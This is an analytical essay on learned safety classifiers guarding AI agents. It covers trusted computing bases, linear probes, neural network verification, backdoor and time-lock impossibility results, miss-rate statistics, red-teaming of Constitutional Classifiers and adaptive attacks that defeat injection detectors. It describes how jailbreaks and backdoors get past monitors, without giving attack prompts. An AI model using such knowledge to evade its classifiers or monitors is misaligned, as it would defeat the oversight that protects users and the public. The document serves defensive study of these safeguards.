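An operator would use a learned classifier to catch harmful text in a permitted email. How much evidence the operator needs about that classifier depends on whether it is part of the trusted computing base.

### Classifiers inside and outside the trusted computing base

A classifier is in the trusted computing base for a rule if missing a violation can let a forbidden act through. If a classifier is placed in front of the gate for the folder-and-tools agent, every request has to pass both. The classifier is outside the base for the folder rule, because the gate will still refuse a forbidden file if the classifier misses the request, but inside it for the weapons rule, because nothing after the classifier checks what a text means.

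*AgentKernel* and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* differ on where classifiers belong, but the two designs look less different under this test. *AgentKernel* uses two language-model classifiers. One checks incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other judges whether a proposed action fits the user's goal when fixed rules cannot decide. The paper's discussion of limitations puts both inside the trusted computing base because their verdicts affect what reaches the agent and what it may do, but the paper's formal list of trusted components omits them. The discussion also acknowledges that the base is large, raises the question of whether the design could do without the second classifier, and leaves proving the design's guarantees to future work.

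*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* puts classifiers outside the trusted computing base because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Ordinary code inside the base decides what to do with each verdict, and it refuses an action if the classifier's confidence is too low. But the paper acknowledges that some policy decisions, such as whether data is sensitive, may depend on a classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a file of patient records "public" with 98% confidence. The trusted code will correctly apply the rule for public data and let the agent send the file. The classifier is therefore still part of the base, even if it is described as unreliable, because the policy depends on its output.

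A classifier also brings other things into the base:

- Its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that developers can turn into a classifier, has about 8 billion.
- Its training data. An attacker who mislabels enough examples can teach the classifier to pass a forbidden topic.
- The software that splits text into tokens and runs the network.
- The graphics chip that usually does the arithmetic, and its driver.

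The Linux driver for AMD graphics chips alone is about 400 times the size of the microkernel platform described earlier. An operator can isolate the driver so that a fault in it cannot corrupt the gate, but the fault could still change the classifier's verdict.

### Whether a smaller classifier helps

Anthropic researchers have tested some very small classifiers. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for cheap ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. One of their methods was a linear probe, which reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation *h* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

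*score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations for each token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer would consist of 4,097 numbers.

The probe has to combine evidence from many tokens. Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short dangerous passage, so the best low-compute probe used the highest value of a moving average. If ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the plain average is about 0.11. With the researchers' setting, in which each new token counts for half of the moving average, the peak is about 0.9.

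Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 prompts that other Claude models generated by following a written policy. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, and it added almost no computation. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that adds about 25% more computation.

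These results do not cover attackers who know about the probes. Human attackers wrote 2,500 of the harmful test prompts, but they were attacking other models and had no access to the probes. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

An operator who relies on a probe to enforce the weapons rule also brings the monitored model into the trusted computing base. The probe's 4,097 numbers are easy to protect from tampering, but the activations it reads depend on the model's billions of weights. Retraining or replacing the model can change what its activations mean, so the operator would have to test the probe again and probably retrain it. The proof of the PocketFlow gate, by contrast, holds for any model.

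A separate classifier avoids this dependence, but a classifier 2% the size of a model with 100 billion weights still has 2 billion. Nobody can read that many weights the way Anderson wanted people to read a monitor's code, so any proof about the classifier has to come from a program that analyses the network.

### How neural network verification works

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. For a monitor, the natural property is that the score *f*(*x*) stays above the blocking threshold τ for every harmful input:

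*f(x) > τ for every x in the region R*

One common method passes bounds through the network layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between 0 and 1. It computes two intermediate values and then a score:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*

*h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)*

*score = 2 − h₁ − h₂*

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a standard building block that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the monitor blocks everything with a score above 0.5. Since *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −1 and 1, *h₁* and *h₂* each lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low a bound to prove that the score always exceeds 0.5.

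The property is still true. Whichever input is larger, one of *h₁* and *h₂* is zero, so the score never falls below 1. The method missed this because it bounded the two values separately and lost the connection between them. Such losses tend to accumulate as networks get deeper. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the bounds become too loose to be informative.

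A verifier can avoid the loss by treating "*x₁* is larger" and "*x₂* is larger" as separate cases. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, just as each branch can double the number of paths through a program. Practical verifiers rule out most cases early, but not always. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The paper verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

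Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. In 2022 their annual competition, VNN-COMP, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. However, the difficulty also depends on the region of inputs that the proof must cover. If the region is tiny, for instance because only a few pixels may change, most ReLUs stay on one side of zero and create no extra cases. A proof for a large network may therefore cover only a tiny region of inputs.

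Tiny regions are useful for images because slightly changing every pixel leaves the subject of the picture the same, but text has no equivalent change. A proof could cover every version of a sentence in which synonyms replace some of the words, which is about 10^14 sentences if each of 20 words has five choices. It would not cover the same request in another language, in code words or spread over several messages. For content rules, which lack a specification, the hardest step is choosing a region that contains the harmful texts and little else.

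Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Most verifiers model a classifier using exact real numbers, but computers round. In 64-bit floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A monitor that blocks scores above 0.6 would block the first result but not the second. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved. A sound verifier has to model the rounding or require a margin larger than the greatest possible error.

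### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail classifier

Kezins and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by verifying only the last layer. The earlier layers reduce the whole prompt to one list of activations, which the last layer turns into a score with the same formula as a linear probe. This let them define a harmful region in terms of activations instead of words.

The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, based on Llama-3.1-8B and two older, much smaller language models, BERT and GPT-2. To define the harmful region, they ran 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, through each classifier and recorded the activations that reached the last layer. They then drew a box around these points, rotated to fit them closely. In another version, they grouped similar points and drew a smaller box around each group.

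A box gives each activation *xᵢ* a lower limit *lᵢ* and an upper limit *uᵢ*. The lowest possible total before σ converts it to a score is:

*z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b*

The formula is exact because each activation can take its worst value independently of the others. The worst value is the lower limit if the weight is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. Since σ increases with *z*, the lowest *z* gives the lowest score. If σ(*z_min*) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

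For example, suppose a logistic classifier has weights *w* = (2, −1) and bias *b* = 0, and its inputs are two activations in a box where the first ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2. The first contributes at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the second at least −1 × 2 = −2. The lowest total is therefore −1, which gives a score of about 0.27. A proof that the score never falls below a threshold of 0.4 fails, and the counterexample is the corner (0.5, 2).

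That corner may not correspond to any harmful prompt. Suppose the researchers drew this box around two known prompts, at (0.5, 0) and (1, 2). Their scores are 0.73 and 0.5, so the classifier catches both. The corner combines the first activation of one prompt with the second activation of the other, and there may be no text that produces that combination.

In the experiment, every arrangement of boxes contained a counterexample, for all three classifiers and at every threshold tested. Kezins and colleagues call these counterexamples safety holes. They cannot turn a counterexample back into text, so they looked for real failures by scoring the prompts they had used to build the boxes. Some known harmful prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds.

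This confirms that the classifiers have real misses, but it also makes the formal result less surprising. A box that contains one missed prompt must fail the test. BERT missed 14 of 100 harmful test prompts at its balanced threshold, so a box around 10,000 similar prompts had almost no chance of passing. Running the classifier on those prompts would have revealed the failure without formal verification. The method would add more if it certified a box, because the proof would cover points that nobody had tested.

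Even a certified box might cover few new prompts. When the researchers built a single box for Llama from 9,900 harmful prompts, it contained only 23% of the harmful prompts they had held back. A new prompt falls outside the box if any of its 4,096 activations is outside the range seen in those 9,900 prompts. Each activation has a 2 in 9,901 chance of this. If the activations were independent, the chance that all 4,096 stayed within range would be about 44%, so a low figure is expected. The box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the held-back harmful prompts but also many harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged the whole box would raise many false alarms.

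### Probabilistic coverage

Kezins and colleagues also tried a less demanding kind of guarantee. They modelled the harmful activations as one or more bell-shaped clouds (Gaussian distributions) and calculated how much of this distribution the classifier would flag. Because the last layer only adds up weighted activations, each cloud produces totals that also follow a bell curve. If a cloud has centre μ and covariance Σ, which describes its spread, the totals have mean *m* = *w*·μ + *b* and variance *s*² = *w*ᵀΣ*w*. With Φ as the standard cumulative normal distribution, the share above the threshold is:

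*coverage = 1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m) / s)*

For example, if *m* and *s* are both 1 and the threshold is 0.4, the coverage is about 92%.

Each classifier had two thresholds. One balanced misses against false alarms, and the other was low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts. For Llama, the two were the same. The prompt counts in the table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test prompts caught (of 100) | Harmless test prompts flagged (of 100) | Probabilistic coverage |
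|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT reaches 100% coverage, but at that threshold it also flags 59 of 100 harmless prompts. An operator could get full coverage from any classifier by flagging every prompt.

The coverage figures also do not match the test results. At the balanced thresholds, GPT-2 has the highest coverage but caught the fewest harmful prompts, while Llama caught all of them with only 80% coverage. The test results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 200 prompts, but a more likely reason for the mismatch is that real activations do not follow the assumed bell curves. For Llama, the researchers also had to ignore correlations between activations, because 10,000 prompts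 were too few to estimate them. Coverage is calculated exactly, but for a modelled distribution, so it does not measure the share of real harmful prompts that the classifier will catch.

Both methods start after the rest of the network has run. An attacker who rewords a request changes the activations and may move them outside every region the researchers defined, and a proof about the last layer cannot rule this out. The regions also cover only toxicity, the one kind of harm in the data, so a proof about them would provide no assurance about requests involving weapons.

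### Arguments that verification is impossible

Some theorists cite impossibility theorems to argue that better tools cannot close these gaps. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys many impossibility theorems and finds that some are too specific or rely on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for someone else. The company can add a hidden check for a digital signature encoded in small details of the input. Anyone with the secret key can then change the verdict by slightly altering an input. A tester who can only submit inputs will not find the backdoor, because finding it would require forging a signature.

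An inspector with access to the weights might notice the signature check. However, for certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used for training. They prove that no efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data. For such networks, an efficient verifier that never approves a backdoored one must also reject nearly all honestly trained ones, since otherwise its approvals would distinguish the two.

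These proofs assume that the trainer is dishonest and that standard cryptographic assumptions hold, so they do not show that honestly trained classifiers contain backdoors. An operator can also do more than inspect the finished network, for instance by training the classifier in-house or requiring proof that the random numbers used in training came from a fair source. The proofs are still a strong reason to count the trainer as part of what the operator trusts.

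*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model can do enough computation to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter can't. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can tell such prompts from harmless ones.

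The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every model is one of them. It also does not rule out effective filters that use as much computation as the model or read its internal activations. A linear probe might detect the request after the model has decoded it. Here the probe benefits from depending on the monitored model, even though that dependence enlarges the trusted computing base.

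Different limits apply to a monitor that judges computer programs, such as those a coding agent writes. No set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*). Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that a finite blacklist of dangerous programs always misses some.

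Both results concern monitors that must be right about every program. A monitor can still refuse some safe programs, as the folder gate does when it blocks a harmless read outside the folder. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list can sometimes include everything the monitor must allow and nothing it must refuse. The monitor can also let a program run and stop it just before a forbidden action, as Schneider's monitors do. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare and mostly ones an adversary would have to construct. The theorem is about what programs do when they run, so it does not directly apply to a classifier that judges whether a text is harmful.

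The broadest claim is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency. He argues that every finite set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through, whatever technology they use. His argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The unprovable statements in his argument have the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short and infinitely many harmful prompts, so the statement is true of all but finitely many harmful prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for some prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement that the checker accepts, and print the prompt. This program contains only a fixed set of instructions and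 the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove any such statement once *n* is large enough.

The argument shows a limit on proofs about program length, but Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. A guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, which is a different question from how short a program could print it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would stop all the harmful ones without proving anything about program length. The search program also has to go through the prompts the policy forbids, so the proof assumes a program can already identify them.

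Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones is logically possible, but it would be far too long for anyone to write or check.

His practical observations are more convincing than the theorem. He points out that language is ambiguous, and that a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. He also notes that his proof gives attackers no way to find a prompt that works, and that adding rules against newly discovered attacks makes their task harder. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* recommends continuous updating for this reason. Frequent updates make sense for a classifier that nobody can prove complete, but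 each one can change the weights, so proofs and test results for the previous version may no longer apply.

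## What testing can establish about a classifier's miss rate

Nobody can prove that a classifier will catch every request for help with weapons, so operators estimate its miss rate by sending it harmful requests and counting the ones it lets through. The reliability of that estimate depends on how many different requests they send and whether real attackers would send similar ones.

### How many test cases a claim needs

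Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is *p*, and testers send it *n* harmful requests that they chose independently. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a test with no misses is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The highest miss rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is therefore the solution of:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

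After 100 cases without a miss, the upper bound is 3%, so Kezins and colleagues' Llama classifier could have a miss rate of 3% despite its clean test result. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests takes about 30,000 cases without a miss. If it misses one case, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required number of cases rises to about 47,000.

Independent cases are also hard to find. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a test of them on 5,681 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, that used disguises absent from the training data. About 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers, so the classifiers missed about 5% of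 the attempts that got past the model.

All these attempts were variations on ten questions about chemical weapons, with about 568 attempts per question. If a classifier misses one variation, it is more likely to miss others on the same question. Suppose the correlation between attempts on the same question is 0.1, a value assumed for illustration. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of cases by 1 + 567 × 0.1, or about 58, which leaves the equivalent of 98 independent cases. The uncertainty in the 4.4% would then be about 4 percentage points either way, instead of 0.5.

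Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before these classifiers existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs such as flight controls, which may need failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. To establish that rate by the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to run a program for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take 34 years.

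Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. The same reasoning applies to a classifier. If every miss rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that a classifier that has caught all *n* test cases will catch the next *n* is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), which is about one half for large *n*.

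Unlike the folder gate, a classifier has no proof to supplement testing. But its target is usually much less demanding than one failure in a billion hours, and a large company can afford 30,000 test cases. A bigger problem than the number of tests is the calculation's assumption that the test cases and the real cases come from the same source.

### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

The example from Christodorescu and colleagues of a monitor that is right 99% of the time shows how quickly repeated attempts add up. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

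*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

If a classifier misses 1% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one attack past it in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance for 100 attempts below 1%, the miss rate has to be about 1 in 10,000. Even then, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance.

Real attackers learn from each refusal, but this calculation assumes they submit different texts at random. Suppose a classifier always misses one unusual style of request, which makes up 1% of the test set, and catches everything else. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the style will succeed every time. The miss rate can't be used to predict how long that discovery will take.

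*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of the adapted ones.

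Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text for a separate model, as a safety monitor does. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

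The study's conditions favoured the attackers. The automated search could read each detector's confidence score, which an operator would normally hide, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. At least three of the detectors were small networks based on BERT. But the human participants often had little information about the defence and still got through. The study is strong evidence that a low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks can be almost useless for predicting the miss rate on other attacks, although it does not show how much effort it would take to defeat a larger, better-protected classifier.

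### Red-teaming results for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its classifiers, which is called red-teaming. Its main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to build a weapon, so one partial answer matters much less.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

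This was a good result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. The results also varied a lot by question. By the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a test with ten other questions could have given a different impression.

One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug in the software around the output classifier. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Even when a classifier is correct, the operator depends on ordinary code to act on its output.

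Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025. In it, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. The challenge gave participants automatic feedback on whether an answer was harmful enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

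Anthropic later built a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
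| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anthropic designed the last version for everyday use, and it was tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

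The downward trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the last version were as vulnerable as the first, it would have done this well by chance about 15% of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not the same as a miss rate of 1 in 198,000. The vulnerability count leaves out attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer, and it counts each successful strategy once, although an attacker could use it many times.

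Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the reward programme found no jailbreak for the third version that produced answers matching an unguarded model's on every question. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

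Government testers have been more successful than the participants in Anthropic's reward programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and used them to get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems have become harder to break. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

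The institute found that other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get past the same safeguards than biological ones, and that some recent models could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also shows uneven protection, with jailbreak times ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours for different companies' latest models.

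More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. A test result therefore applies to one version of one system and one kind of harm, and an operator can't assume the next model will do as well.

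### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than genuine ones. Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their 2025 work on probes that harmful requests make up a negligible share of real traffic. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 false alerts a day and an average of 9.5 genuine ones.

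| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 9,990,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,050 is genuine, even though the classifier seems accurate. If each alert took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to find nine or ten harmful requests a day.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with an alert. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests out of 10 million annoys some users but may be acceptable, while closing 10,000 accounts would not be. The operator can also reserve strong measures for users who set off several alerts. If each user sends 20 requests a day and false alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless user sets off three or more in a day is about one in a million. Among the service's 500,000 users, that averages fewer than one user a day.

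In practice, false alarms from the same user are correlated. A chemistry student sends many requests that look suspicious for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. A rule based on repeated alerts would therefore keep singling out some harmless users.

Anthropic has considerably reduced its classifiers' false alarms. The deployable classifiers of early 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, which would be about 5,000 a day in the example service. The linear probe would send about 550,000 requests a day to the larger classifier, which explains why the first stage has to use little compute.

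Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The comparison in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' paper suggests a smaller improvement. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Real traffic provides good evidence about false alarms, because nearly all of it is harmless, but very little evidence about misses. In the example, the classifier misses one harmful request every two days, among about 20 million that it doesn't flag, so reviewers who sampled unflagged requests at random would have to read about 20 million to find one miss. A fall in alerts is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people are attacking the system or that more of them are getting through.

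### How a miss differs from a software defect

A rule-based gate can fail too, but its defects are easier to repair. A programmer can usually trace a known defect to the lines or list entry responsible. For example, removing `ping` from the list of commands exempt from approval closes that route for every address an agent might try to look up. If the gate has a proof, the team can rerun it after the repair. The proof will fail if the new version breaks the policy for any request, including requests unlike the one that revealed the defect.

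A classifier's verdict on one text depends on weights that also determine its verdicts on all other texts, so the developer cannot correct one miss in isolation. Retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks will probably teach the classifier to catch them, but it may also make the classifier miss harmful requests that the old version caught. Testers will notice these new misses only if those requests are in their test set.

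Retraining also reduces the available test evidence, because a jailbreak used as a training example no longer works as an independent test. Each update resets *n* in the 3/*n* rule, the count of cases tested without a miss, to zero. Testers can quickly rerun an old set of 30,000 cases, but the results become weaker evidence about new attacks each time developers use them to improve the classifier.

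Evidence is mixed on whether retraining protects against unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more held-out jailbreaks when trained on more data and more kinds of disguise. But when Nasr and colleagues tested three defences trained on known attacks, their adapted attacks defeated all three. Training on past attacks seems to help against similar attacks, but much less against an attacker who looks for what the training left out.

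Some repairs are guaranteed not to add new misses. If a developer lowers the threshold and changes nothing else, the classifier still blocks everything it blocked before. The same is true if the developer adds a rule that can only block. These repairs produce more false alarms, as Kezins and colleagues' BERT classifier did at its lower threshold.

Developers can sometimes also find a cause that many misses share. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and attackers exploited this because neither classifier received the whole conversation. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads both, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half. This change is more like repairing a design flaw than learning a list of examples. It removed one known weakness, but nobody could check that it was the last, and red-teamers still found a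 universal jailbreak for the new design after about 100 hours of work.

### Whether higher costs and fast updates are enough

Supporters of these classifiers do not claim that they are perfect. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that work take far more effort to find, and that developers can quickly adapt the classifiers to new ones. A safeguard can be worth using even if some attacks succeed, and the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours in the UK tests is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder.

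Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the earlier system. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could lower the score less.

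Sharma and colleagues add that a weapon requires many steps, so an attacker needs many good answers. In a simplified version of their model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because an attacker can use it at every step, which is why red-teamers look for one.

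The value of fast updates can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose attackers search constantly, take *S* hours on average to find a working jailbreak, and can use it until the developer repairs the classifier *R* hours later. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is:

*R / (S + R)*

If attackers need 30 hours to find a jailbreak and the developer needs 48 hours to fix it, a working jailbreak exists about 62% of the time. Reducing the repair time to one hour lowers this to about 3%. But if attackers need only 10 minutes, a working jailbreak exists 86% of the time even with one-hour repairs. A company therefore needs both to make jailbreaks slower to find and to fix them quickly.

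The developer also has to find out that a jailbreak exists, which may take much longer than the repair because criminals, unlike participants in a reward programme, keep their successes secret. Anthropic argues that attackers usually set off many alerts while they search, so it can investigate users who do this repeatedly. This seems likely to catch careless attackers, but less likely to catch those who spread their attempts over many accounts. The published tests don't measure how often such monitoring works.

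Some harms also leave no time for an update. A repair the next day prevents most of the damage from a jailbreak that lets someone send spam, but if the jailbreak has given someone complete instructions for a weapon, the repair can only stop others from getting them. The time and money needed to find a jailbreak may not deter well-funded attackers either. Thirty hours is less than a week's work for one expert, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who cleared its public challenge.

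The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for safeguards. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper and to spread to systems with weaker protection, but argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare. The argument depends on safeguards making attacks harder, rather than on a particular miss rate. The tests support this for some systems and some kinds of harm.

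The delay does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who runs such a model can switch off a separate classifier and cheaply remove the model's refusal training, and the developer cannot update the copies.

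## Combining a verified gate with learned classifiers

An operator who can't prove a classifier correct can still limit the damage its mistakes do. The safest arrangement lets the classifier refuse actions but never approve them. Only the verified gate can permit an action, and the system then carries it out only if the classifier doesn't object:

*allowed(a) = gate permits a AND classifier passes a*

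The system allows only actions that the gate permits, whatever the classifier outputs. The gate can be proved correct for arbitrary classifier verdicts, just as for arbitrary AI actions, so the guarantee still holds if the classifier is retrained or backdoored, or if an attacker controls every verdict.

The classifier should check each action before the gate does, so that the gate records only actions that go ahead. Suppose a rule requires the agent to write a log entry before each payment. If the gate approves the log entry and records it as written, and the classifier then blocks it, the gate will permit a payment that has no log entry. The gate must also check the exact action that the system will carry out, and the classifier must not be able to write to the gate's memory.

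The system should also refuse when the classifier crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* adopts this rule, denying an action by default while its classification is incomplete. Under this rule, a classifier that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would stop the agent for about nine hours a year. But if the operator lets requests through during outages, an attacker can bypass the classifier by overloading it.

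Suppose that one of the three tools on the example agent's list sends messages. The two checks then combine as follows:

| Requested action | Classifier | Gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file outside the folder | Misses it | Refuses | Blocked |
| Send instructions for a weapon | Catches it | Permits, because the tool is on the list | Blocked |
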